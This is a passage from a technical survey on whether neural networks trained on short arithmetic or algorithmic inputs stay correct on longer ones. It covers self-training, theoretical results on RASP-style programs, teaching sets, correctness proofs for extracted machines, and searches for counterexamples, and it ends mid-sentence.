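The network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits stayed above 99% accuracy up to 34 digits. It got 99.7% of answers entirely right when averaged over all pairs in which the longer number had 34 digits. Ibrahimli and colleagues do not report how many sums they tested for each pair of lengths. They checked only the digits of the answer, not whether the network ended it in the right place. A version that always ran 40 loops learned the trained lengths but did far worse on numbers of 21 to 30 digits, though they trained only one such network.

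The adaptive network used more loops for longer answers. The correct digits became readable in its internal state one after another, from the units digit up. This suggests that the network repeats a digit-by-digit rule, but the researchers did not intervene in the computation to test whether the network depends on this pattern.

In both studies, networks trained on longer numbers extended further, even as a multiple of the trained length:

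| Longest numbers in training | Limit with index hints and position codes | Limit with adaptive loops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 13 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 34 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | not trained |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 72 digits |

The networks and accuracy criteria differ between columns, so comparing the columns doesn't show which design is better. The number of examples can't explain the trend in the index-hint column, because the networks trained on up to 10 digits had 120 million examples, while those trained on up to 40 digits had 30 million.

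Networks with more built-in information about addition have stayed accurate on longer numbers. Ibrahimli and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a code for its place within its number, and a network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached 99% accuracy at 100 digits. Cho and colleagues gave digits in the same column the same position code, and a network trained on numbers of up to 30 digits stayed above 95% accuracy up to 200 digits. In both cases, the designers solved part of the problem themselves by marking which digits belong together.

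### Training on the network's own answers

A network that is nearly always right one digit beyond its training range can make its own training data for that length. Lee and colleagues used this idea in their self-improving transformers. They first trained a network on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, as described at the start. The network then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, trained on those answers together with the original data, and moved on to 18 digits. It continued one digit per round, and its accuracy was still nearly perfect at 100 digits.

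The network had no correct answers to learn from beyond 16 digits, so any errors could carry over into later rounds. If each round lowered accuracy by just 0.1%, for example, the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits would reduce it to 92%. In practice, accuracy at the next length was usually lower than that of the network's own training data, so poor data could start a rapid decline.

Harder tasks needed filters to remove bad answers. When sums were written with the leading digit first, training on unfiltered answers soon made the network worse. Many wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a network first trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

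For multiplication, they trained five networks and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. Individual networks averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, but 93.3% of the answers kept by the vote were correct. With both the vote and the length filter, networks that started at 5 × 5 digits reached nearly perfect accuracy at 9 × 9. These networks also wrote out intermediate steps, as in the original training data.

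Voting can't remove an error that all five networks make, just as averaging Neural GPUs did not fix their errors on long carries. When all five networks agree on a wrong answer, that answer enters the training data.

### Choosing the lengths in the training data

*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) compared four ways of choosing training lengths. The LSTMs read strings such as aaabbbccc, in which each letter appears n times, and predicted which letters could come next. Values of n in training ranged from 1 to 50 and were either equally common or weighted toward short strings, long strings, or both extremes.

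Networks trained on equal shares of every string length generally remained correct on the longest inputs. When most training strings were long, networks often failed on short ones, even though they handled many longer strings correctly. The researchers trained ten networks in each setting, and networks with nearly the same training loss could begin to fail at very different lengths, as in the later transformer experiments.

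Later work supports the idea that the mixture of training lengths matters. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another. The networks worked on inputs up to about twice the maximum training length if training included all lengths up to that maximum, but they did not work on longer inputs if every training example had the same length. Saxena and colleagues found that, for parity, equal shares of each length were not best.

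Jelassi and colleagues found that adding a few long examples to the training set could greatly improve how well networks multiply long numbers. Networks trained to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers failed completely when the first number had six digits. When the researchers replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with ones in which the first number had 35 digits, the newly trained networks were nearly 100% accurate at both 5 and 35 digits. The researchers call this method priming. It did not work with fewer than 25 long examples.

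But priming with 35-digit numbers helped only at 35 digits, and priming with even lengths helped only at even lengths. To get above 95% accuracy at every length up to 35, the researchers needed 500 examples spread over every length from 6 to 35. Priming therefore teaches a network chosen lengths efficiently, but it doesn't make the network correct on lengths missing from its training data.

Later experiments confirm that long examples are valuable, but they do not confirm this particular result. Lee and colleagues describe self-improvement as an automated form of priming, which also supplies examples at each new length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, found that networks can learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones with the same total number of symbols. They tested networks on inputs five times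 as long as those in training, but on simpler tasks than multiplication.

One task is to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A string of 14 letters can't contain all of them, so training on such strings would give the network no examples with the answer yes. If letters are drawn uniformly, about three in a million 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, compared with 60% of 50-letter strings. Longer strings make these decisive cases common, much as balanced sampling does for carries.

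### Which tasks should extend

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. The rule uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can apply a function to every symbol, or pick out earlier symbols that meet a condition and combine them. It can't use loops, and it can do very little arithmetic with positions. It can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't find the middle of the input.

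According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if:

- one transformer can perform the task at every length
- a short RASP-L program can express the method
- the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture also assumes that the network has been trained until it does almost perfectly on the training distribution.

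To copy an input whose symbols are all different, a program can find the symbol it has just written and output the one that follows it. If symbols repeat, several places match, and the program has to keep track of exact positions. Transformers generalized to inputs longer than those in training when copying distinct symbols, but not when copying repeated ones. They also generalized on counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol, which have short programs. On addition and parity, for which the researchers found no short program, they did no better than chance when inputs were at least five symbols longer than in training.

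The researchers then changed the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them. With index hints and the units digit first, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, including sums with the longest possible carries. For parity, the researchers had the network write down the running answer after each 1, and most networks trained on more than 35 bits solved 50-bit inputs. The researchers predicted these improvements, which makes them better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, but an increase from 40 to 50 digits is small.

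Some researchers doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training might not find the short program even if one exists. The conjecture is also hard to apply in practice, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

### A theorem for an ideal learner

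Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count earlier symbols that meet a condition and then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both letters and comparing the totals.

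The theorem describes an ideal learner that, for each length n, receives the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. It then chooses a transformer that fits all of these outputs and is nearly as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can compute the target, then for all sufficiently large n, the chosen transformer gives the correct output for every input of length up to n.

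The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions. It uses a sample of inputs rather than all of them, may not fit them perfectly, and doesn't explicitly minimise this measure of complexity. The theorem also assumes that the network's internal method doesn't depend on where the input begins in the context window. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extended language, C\*-RASP, but its guarantee also relies on an ideal learner.

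Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP programs cannot compute parity, copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. For copying and addition, the proof splits the input in half. If C-RASP can compute a function, the output can be worked out from the second half and a summary of the first, and the size of that summary grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Addition needs every digit of the first number, so its summary would have to grow in proportion to the length. Index hints avoid this obstacle only up to a fixed number of columns, because each extra column needs a new letter and the theorem assumes a fixed alphabet.

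Experiments with ordinary training largely confirmed the predictions. The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. Networks generally handled the longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that the same theory explains why transformers keep making errors on the flip-flop task, which C-RASP can't express. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the theory the most predictive account known so far.

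### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem by Huang and colleagues guarantees that some training length is enough but doesn't specify it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved the first numerical bounds on that length for certain transformers with one or two layers. Such a network works on longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough that its behaviour on them can simulate its behaviour on the longer ones.

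Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general formula can take the size of a C-RASP program and give a training length that guarantees correctness on longer inputs, even for programs that correspond to two layers. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any two programs always agree by running both on every string up to that length. But a C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve an equation in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. Comparing this program with one that rejects every string would show whether the equation has a solution, and provably no algorithm can decide this for all equations, so the formula can't exist.

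This doesn't rule out a bound for one particular task. There is also a general bound if the transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. Andy Yang and colleagues proved that the training strings then need to be at most exponentially long in the size of the program, and that some programs need strings that long. The compression study gets a polynomial bound, but only by measuring each string's length after compressing its repeated parts.

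Henry and colleagues considered both the length and the number of training strings for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. They compare the trained network with the target network using a hypothetical machine that reads a string and moves through stages, never returning to an earlier one. If the two networks disagree, the machine enters a final stage and stays there. No string can make the machine change stage more than C times, so two networks that agree on every string up to length C agree on all strings.

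Random training strings have to be longer than C, because most strings of that length don't pass through all the stages. With s letters in the alphabet, each new letter moves the machine forward with probability of at least 1/s until it reaches a final stage. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts, each with probability 1/s. For N training strings of length up to K, the error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

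s · B / ((s − 1) · N · a(K))

where B depends on the size of the networks and the required confidence. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee for any number of examples. Near C, a small increase in K can replace a huge number of examples. Beyond about s · C, longer strings help little.

The formula explains the pattern, but its constants are far too large for real networks, so it isn't yet useful for choosing the length of training inputs. It also bounds only the average error on random long strings.

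### Testing claims about longer inputs

If a network gets 1,000 random 100-digit sums right, the 3/n bound puts its error rate on such sums below 0.3%. But long carries are rare even in sums this long. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 sums includes a carry that passes through five or more further columns is only about 35%.

Tests therefore need long inputs with a chosen structure as well as random ones. Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add using index hints and writing the leading digit first. The networks worked on longer random sums but failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Networks trained with every carry length equally common worked on these sums too. The adaptive-loop adders did nearly as well on sums with long carries as on others, until the sums approached the length at which the adders began to fail.

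The two numbers in a sum can also have different lengths. Ibrahimli and colleagues tested every pair of lengths up to a limit, such as 3 and 50 digits. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues sampled both numbers with the same length, so their 100-digit result doesn't cover numbers of different lengths.

Any experiment has to stop at some length. Suzgun and colleagues tested strings in order of length until the network made its fifth error, so they didn't have to choose that length in advance. Each of their languages has only one string for each value of n, so this method tests every string up to the point where it stops. For addition, the number of pairs of numbers grows too fast with length for this method to reach long inputs.

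A network's design can also limit the length of the inputs it handles. The index hints in the 100-digit experiment came from a list of 102 symbols, so the network had no labels for longer answers. The grid adders by Zhechev and Walas had to fit wider numbers on the same grid. An accurate claim about a tested network therefore includes a maximum length. Claiming correctness at every length requires a proof, such as the one Papazov and colleagues gave for the machines they extracted from networks trained on step-by-step records.

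## Can a small, chosen set of examples guarantee correctness on every input?

Nobody can train or test a network on inputs of every length, so a guarantee of correctness on every input has to combine a finite set of examples with an argument that covers the remaining inputs.

The oldest result on the subject is Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone. The learner receives inputs with their correct outputs, one at a time, and proposes a program after each example. Every input eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it changes its program only finitely many times and the final program computes the target function without errors (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Recursive Functions*).

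### What Gold's theorem leaves open

To see why, suppose a learner has seen a function's outputs for the first few whole numbers and has guessed a program that computes it. The remaining outputs could all be 0 or all be 1. These are different functions, so the learner has to change its guess on at least one of them. A program can find such a change by running the learner on longer and longer versions of both continuations, then adopt the continuation that caused the change and repeat the process from there. This produces a computable function on which the learner never stops changing its guess.

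This argument assumes a learner that works for all computable functions. For many smaller classes, a learner can succeed by listing the candidate programs and always naming the first one that fits every example so far. Each wrong program listed before the target fails on some input, and the learner drops it when that input arrives.

The strategy needs a list of programs that always halt, because the learner could wait forever for a program that doesn't. No such list includes every computable function. Given any such list, a program can run the xth program on input x and add 1 to its output, which gives a computable function that differs from every function on the list.

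In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) prove that a limit on running time removes the obstacle, because a learner can then identify any function that a program computes in polynomial time, including addition, multiplication and sorting. If each example also includes a rough upper bound on the computation's running time, a learner can identify every computable function. But the number of examples needed has no set limit and may be enormous, and the learner can't tell whether its current guess is final.

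### Teaching sets

A teacher who knows the target can choose examples that identify it quickly. Goldman and Kearns (1991), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of functions as the smallest number of examples that always lets a teacher single out the target, whichever member of the class it is. In terms of certificate size, this is

TD(H) = max { cert(f, H) : f in H }

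Thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 100 have a teaching dimension of two, because a pair of neighbours such as "37, no" and "38, yes" fixes the threshold. A learner that chose its own questions could need seven, halving the range each time, and random sampling would need about 150 draws on average to include both 37 and 38. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, makes the same comparison for thresholds on a line. With n examples, the error is about 1/n if they are random and about 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses them, while a teacher needs only two examples.

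All of this assumes that the learner computes a threshold. A neural network can compute many other functions, so a small training set can't guarantee correctness unless the network's design, the training method or a check afterwards rules out the wrong ones.

### Listing steps instead of inputs

There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, but long addition has only 200 possible column steps, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry (in binary, there are eight). Suppose a network adds one column at a time, and what it does in each column depends only on these three values. If it is right in all 200 cases, it is right on numbers of any length, because it gets the units column right and each correct column passes the correct carry to the next.

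The network also has to move to the next column and stop in the right place, so a complete list includes those decisions. The argument fails if the network keeps any other information from earlier columns, because its answer in the thousandth column could then depend on the previous 999.

### Programs that call themselves

Reed and de Freitas's Neural Programmer-Interpreter is an LSTM that controls a scratch pad. For addition, the scratch pad has rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, with a pointer to one cell in each row. At each step, the LSTM reads those four cells and either calls a subprogram, such as one that moves the pointers left, or returns to the program that called the current one. The LSTM trains on traces that list every call in a run.

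In the original version, the addition program loops over the columns, and the LSTM's memory carries over from one column to the next. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed the traces so that the program adds one column and then calls itself to add the rest. The LSTM's memory resets to zero at every call, so the LSTM treats each column as the start of a new problem.

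Each call now lasts a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many situations can arise in it. The researchers listed them using a correct reference program. They began with everything the LSTM could read at the start of a call, followed the reference program's next action, and added whatever the LSTM could read after that. Then they chose a set of sums that together produce every listed situation.

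For addition, the set has 20,181 sums, which matches a count by columns. Two neighbouring columns have 10,000 combinations of digits, each with or without an incoming carry, which gives 20,000 cases. The leading column has 81 pairs of non-zero digits, again with or without a carry, which gives 162. The remaining 19 are single-digit sums that include a zero.

Cai and colleagues trained the network on 200 traces of sums with up to three digits. It then reproduced the reference program's steps on all 20,181 sums used to check it. This proves that it correctly adds any two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, and the researchers say that a larger set of checks could remove both restrictions. The guarantee comes from passing every check, not from the 200 training traces.

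Random tests did not show the advantage of recursion for addition. The looping version also added numbers of up to 5,000 digits correctly in every test, but its memory builds up over the whole sum, so the same checks would not prove it correct. In tests of bubble sort, by contrast, the looping version correctly sorted only 6.7% of three-element lists after training on 100 traces of two-element lists, while the recursive version sorted every test list, including lists of 90 elements.

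The number of checks depends on the network's input. Cai and colleagues also made a version of bubble sort in which the network is given only which of two elements is larger, and a single list of ten elements covers all its situations. An earlier version of their quicksort program worked just as well in tests, but they redesigned it because its extra subprograms and observations made the situations hard to list. For inputs such as images of handwritten digits, the number of situations could be infinite.

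### Forty examples for ten-bit addition

A network can also train directly on the list of steps. In the method of Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, a string of bits holds the current state of the computation, and the designers divide it into small blocks. Each training example, or template, gives the output for one possible setting of one block. Binary addition needs four templates per column:

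- The bits 0 and 1 produce the sum bit 1.
- The bits 1 and 0 also produce the sum bit 1.
- The bits 1 and 1 produce a carry.
- A carry moves into the next column.

Adding two ten-bit numbers therefore requires 40 templates, although there are about a million possible pairs. The trained network applies its rules to all blocks at once, rounds each output to 0 or 1, and repeats. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), it first turns the two 1s in the units column into a carry and keeps the 1 in the next column. The carry then moves into that column and combines with the 1 there to produce another carry. The result is 100, or 4.

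The proof concerns two-layer networks of infinite width, which behave like kernel methods throughout training. This lets the researchers calculate the average output over all random starting weights. They encode the templates so that no two of them overlap. If a bit should be 1, its average output is then

w₁ + m · w₀

Here w₁ is the positive contribution of the template that matches the input, and m is the number of templates that don't match but would also set this bit. Each of those contributes w₀, which is negative or zero. The output is positive, and so rounds to 1, if m is less than −w₁/w₀. Addition meets this condition because m is at most 1 and the ratio is at least 4. If the bit should be 0, no matching template sets it, so the average output can't be positive.

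A single network's output varies around this average, so the method averages many networks before rounding. For addition, the number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits. Using enough networks brings the probability that the result is right on every pair of numbers of the chosen length as close to 1 as desired. Longer numbers require a larger input and new training. Back de Luca and colleagues checked their arithmetic results by calculating the infinite-width average on random cases. They trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only on the simpler task of rearranging bits.

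Kernel methods needed a constant fraction of the modular addition table when each number was represented as an arbitrary symbol. Here a tiny set of examples is enough because the designers have already split the numbers into columns and specified what happens in each one.

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) extend the method to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Every node uses the same averaged network to update its bits and then sends some of them to its neighbours. The templates therefore describe one node instead of a whole graph. The researchers prove similar guarantees for breadth-first and depth-first search, which visit all the nodes in different orders, and for Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths.

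These guarantees require a limit on how many neighbours a node can have. The three algorithms also need a different label for each node, so with l-bit labels they work on graphs of up to 2ˡ − 1 nodes, or 1,023 nodes for ten bits. Training networks for these algorithms would have taken too much computation, so the researchers checked the templates separately and instead trained networks on message flooding, which spreads a message from node to node. On trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as they averaged more networks.

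### Shortest paths from a few small graphs

Bellman–Ford starts with a distance of 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. It then repeatedly updates every node v:

new distance of v = min over u of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

The minimum covers v's neighbours and v, which has an edge of length 0 to itself. After K updates, each node's value is the length of the shortest path from the source to that node using at most K edges.

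Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, use a graph network that already takes a minimum over neighbours. Training determines what it calculates for each neighbour and what it does with the minimum. The smallest version has five adjustable numbers, and wherever its outputs are positive, it computes

w · min(a · distance + b · length + c) + d

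This is one Bellman–Ford update if wa = 1, wb = 1 and wc + d = 0. A few paths of different lengths are enough to force these conditions, much as two points determine a straight line. Nerem and colleagues use eight graphs, each a path with one or two edges. They prove that if the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then on any graph its error for one update is at most ε times the correct distance, plus ε.

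Larger networks have many more weights, so they could fit the training graphs and compute something else on other graphs. The researchers therefore add a penalty for every non-zero weight:

loss = average error on the training graphs + η · (number of non-zero weights)

A network needs a minimum number of non-zero weights to solve the chosen training graphs accurately, and Bellman–Ford needs exactly that number. These graphs are mostly short paths. The theorem requires a loss within ε of the lowest possible value, where ε is smaller than η and η is below a stated limit. One unnecessary non-zero weight would add η to the loss, putting it outside this range. The remaining weights must then carry out Bellman–Ford to within a small error. On any graph with non-negative edge lengths, the network's distances after K updates have a relative error of at most Mε, where M is the number of reachable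 nodes in the training graphs.

This guarantees approximate distances, but if all edge lengths are whole numbers, rounding gives exact distances as long as Mε times the distance is below one half. The lowest possible loss has a known formula, so researchers can check whether a trained network meets the condition. However, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient training will produce a network that meets it.

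Nerem and colleagues trained a network on a few small path graphs to perform two updates, and its average relative error on random graphs with 1,000 nodes was 0.35%. During training they penalised the size of the weights rather than the number of non-zero weights, because gradient descent can't directly reduce that number. A network trained without the penalty had an error of 1.83%. When they ran each network three times in a row to perform six updates, the error was 0.41% with the penalty and 9.5% without it.

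### Traces without internal states

Papazov and colleagues also train on traces, but their traces contain less information than those of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. A hand-written machine moves around an unlimited grid. At each step, it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol and moves. The trace records these three things but not the machine's internal state. The same symbol can require different actions at different times, for example depending on whether there is a carry, so the network has to learn its own way to store the information it needs.

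The network's memory is a list of numbers, h. After reading a symbol x, the network multiplies h by a learned matrix for that symbol:

new h = A[x] · h

Other learned matrices map h to scores for each possible symbol to write and each possible move, and the network picks the highest-scoring symbol and move.

Every arithmetic training set includes all pairs of single-digit numbers, plus random pairs of up to three digits for addition or five for multiplication. The binary addition set has only 25 traces, four of which are the single-digit pairs. The decimal addition set has 250, the binary multiplication set 100, and the decimal multiplication set 10,000.

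The researchers tested the networks on ten random pairs of numbers at each length. Because the Neural GPU had failed on some very regular inputs, they also tested every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777…7 + 444…4. To pass, a network had to get every action right. Several networks passed up to the longest lengths tested, 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes about 50 million steps, because the machine reads one cell at a time and must move back and forth between the numbers. Success depended on the training schedule, and longer training did not always help.

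Even these tests almost never include a long carry run, in which one carry passes through many columns. In a sum of two repeated-digit numbers of equal length, either every column generates its own carry or none does. Random pairs rarely contain long runs either. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a network can compute a sum such as 999…9 + 1.

Training on every binary sum of numbers with up to three digits would not guarantee correctness either. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that matches the correct 11-state machine step by step on all of these sums but stops too early on some longer ones. Five of the six training setups whose networks were large enough to represent the wrong machine still reached the 5,000-digit limit. Gradient training seems to favour the correct rule here, but no theorem explains why.

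### From trained networks to proofs

To get a guarantee, Papazov and colleagues convert a trained network into a machine with few states, in one of two ways. The first is to run the network on random inputs, group nearly identical values of h into states, and merge states until each has only one possible next step for each symbol. The second is to train a version of the network in which h holds the probability of each state. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the extracted machine always moves to the most likely next state.

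The proofs match each state of the extracted machine to a stage of the correct algorithm. They show that when the two are at a matching state and stage, they take the same action and move to a state and stage that also match, so by induction they agree for any number of steps. GPT-6 Astra generated eight of these proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and a program checked the finite lists of steps. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including pairs of unequal length.

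The researchers also trained networks on traces of a machine that runs other programs. The traces covered only five different programs, yet the researchers proved that the machines extracted from the networks can run every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input. Turing machines are the standard theoretical model of a computer.

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of grid machines, a length such that if the two machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. So each extracted machine needs its own proof.

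For the proofs to cover the neural networks themselves, the networks have to meet further conditions:

- **Grouped states:** every future run of the network has to fit the extracted machine. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.
- **Probabilities:** h has to stay within a fixed distance ε of the intended state at every step, on every valid input. The right action's score also has to beat every other score by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score.

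Experiments support these conditions but can't prove them for inputs of every length. In some networks, the probability of the second most likely next state was about one in ten million. If that much probability moved to wrong states at each step and never returned, wrong states would hold more than 99% of the probability after 50 million steps. Longer training with a stronger penalty reduced these probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer could represent, which makes the condition much more plausible.

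### How much of the algorithm do people supply?

An obvious objection is that these methods work because their designers have already built in the algorithm. All of them do supply more than ordinary pairs of inputs and outputs:

| Method | What people supply | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive programs | Full traces with subprogram calls, a scratch pad, memory resets, a reference program for the checks | Every valid input of any length, once the network passes the checks |
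| Templates | Every local rule, the division into blocks, the encoding, the loop and rounding | Every input of a fixed size, with high probability, for infinitely wide networks |
| Shortest-path networks | The minimum over neighbours, chosen graphs, some partly completed distances, a penalty on weights | Approximate distances on any graph with non-negative edge lengths, if the loss is low enough |
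| Traces without internal states | A record of what a correct machine reads, writes and does, and an unlimited grid | Every valid input for the extracted machine, and for the network under further conditions |

For templates, the objection is largely right. The 40 examples are the rules of binary addition, and anyone who can write them down could write an adding program instead. The theorem still shows that gradient training can store these rules in a neural network without interference between them.

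The objection is weaker for the other methods, because small changes in training affected their results, which would not happen if their designers had built in the whole algorithm. The looping bubble sort failed on lists of three elements, although it had the same scratch pad and training problems as the recursive one. The graph network trained without a penalty had five times the error of the one trained with it, although both had the same design and training graphs. The networks of Papazov and colleagues had to develop their own internal states, and some training schedules did not produce a working network.

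However, all four methods need someone who already knows a correct procedure, so none of them shows how to get a guarantee for an algorithm that nobody knows. They are more useful when people can carry out a procedure and want a network to do it reliably, perhaps as part of a larger system. Nerem and colleagues suggest using their shortest-path network this way.

### Why exponentially large certificates do not rule this out

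One extra gate or attention head can make the smallest set of examples that guarantees correctness exponentially large, because the added component can change the answer on a single input. These methods still give guarantees because they exclude such a component or don't rely on the examples alone.

The recursive addition program reads only one column at a time and keeps no state from earlier calls, so it cannot recognise a particular 32-digit number. It could still get a step wrong, but the 20,181 checks cover every step. In the shortest-path network, the weights for an extra component would raise the loss too far above its minimum.

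Many networks fit the 40 addition templates but are wrong on other inputs. The theorem by Back de Luca and colleagues allows for such networks, but shows that training very wide networks from random weights and then averaging enough of them is very unlikely to produce a wrong answer. Similarly, the 25 traces for binary addition fit both the correct machine and the 14-state machine that stops too early. The proof rules out that error using the machine extracted from the trained network. No set of examples could rule it out for a network treated as a black box.

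Small teaching sets also exist only for some algorithms. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learner can identify every function computable in linear time from sets of traces whose total size is polynomial in the size of the machine. Long addition is an easy case because all of its steps occur in short sums. Some small machines do something new only after a very long run, so no set of shorter traces includes that behavior.

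## How can errors that random tests miss be found or ruled out?

Most trained networks come without a proof of correctness, and a random test can miss their rare errors. A tester can search for a counterexample or try to prove that none exists. A single counterexample shows that the network isn't exactly correct, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Running the network on every input shows whether it is exactly correct. The solver that Lee, Oozeer and Quirke used on transformer programs also shows this, provided it finishes. Both methods become too slow as inputs get longer.

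### Comparing a network with an automaton

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) study LSTMs and GRUs that read a string and accept or reject it. They build a simple imitation of the network, an automaton with a finite number of states, and look for strings on which the two differ.

To build it, they use L\*, a 1987 procedure by Angluin that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language. The second is whether a proposed automaton is right and, if not, which string shows the mistake. Here the trained network acts as the teacher. Answering the first question only takes one run of the network. The second is probably intractable to answer exactly, so the researchers approximate an answer with a second automaton, called the abstraction:

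1. L\* runs the network on many short strings and proposes an automaton that fits the results.
2. The program builds the abstraction from the network's internal state, which is a list of numbers. It divides the space of possible lists into regions and treats each region as one state.
3. It follows both automata symbol by symbol until they disagree about a string.
4. It runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* uses the string to build a better one. If the abstraction was wrong, the program splits one of its regions.
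5. It repeats this until the two automata agree or time runs out.

The network and the proposed automaton actually disagree on every string that L\* receives in step 4. Such a string is a counterexample only if the network breaks the intended rule on it, and the tester needs to know the rule to check this.

One LSTM was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It made no errors on 20,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct automaton. The program kept searching for another 85 seconds and found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

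### Unbalanced brackets and invalid addresses

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU to accept strings of letters and brackets in which every bracket has a partner. It was right on all 44,697 training strings, which had brackets nested up to 11 deep. During extraction, L\* proposed automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting. Then, in a step that took 10.7 seconds, the program found that the network accepted an unbalanced string of nested brackets with a "v" inside.

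The researchers also tried random sampling in place of the abstraction, testing up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first. In 400 seconds, sampling found no errors in the network, and the automaton it produced handled brackets nested only two deep, compared with eight for the abstraction method. With an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets, the chance that a random six-symbol string is "((()))" is about 1 in 482 million.

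Uniform sampling is a weak baseline here, since a tester could instead make balanced strings and alter them slightly, as the researchers did for the training data. But this kind of test can also miss errors. Another of their networks, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or on 2,000 test strings from the same source, half of them valid addresses. The program found in a few seconds that the LSTM accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The researchers had made invalid examples by altering valid addresses, so such short strings were probably rare in both sets.

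The method works best on networks that have learned a simple rule. In 36 of 54 experiments with small, randomly generated languages, the extraction finished with an automaton for exactly the intended language. The email network's behaviour was so irregular that L\* had built an automaton with 134 states when the researchers stopped it after 400 seconds, and that automaton predicted the network's answers barely better than chance.

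Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. In one run, the two agreed, but the resulting two-state automaton matched the network poorly. In 2026, Papazov and colleagues proved their extracted machines correct, but the proofs apply to the original networks only under further conditions.

### Evolving harder problems

A small automaton can't describe a network whose answers are formulas. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) searched for errors in a 2019 transformer that integrates formulas, meaning that it tries to find a formula whose derivative is the given one. On three test sets, the transformer's ten best answers included a correct one for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems.

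Integration suits an automatic search for errors because a program can check the network's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original problem. It can therefore test new problems without solving them first. The search starts with a few seed problems and changes them at random, for example by replacing a number or adding a term. It scores each new problem, stores the best in an archive, and groups similar problems. It then uses the best of each group as the next seeds, so it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

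The score determines what the search finds. To look for failures close to problems that the network can solve, the researchers used

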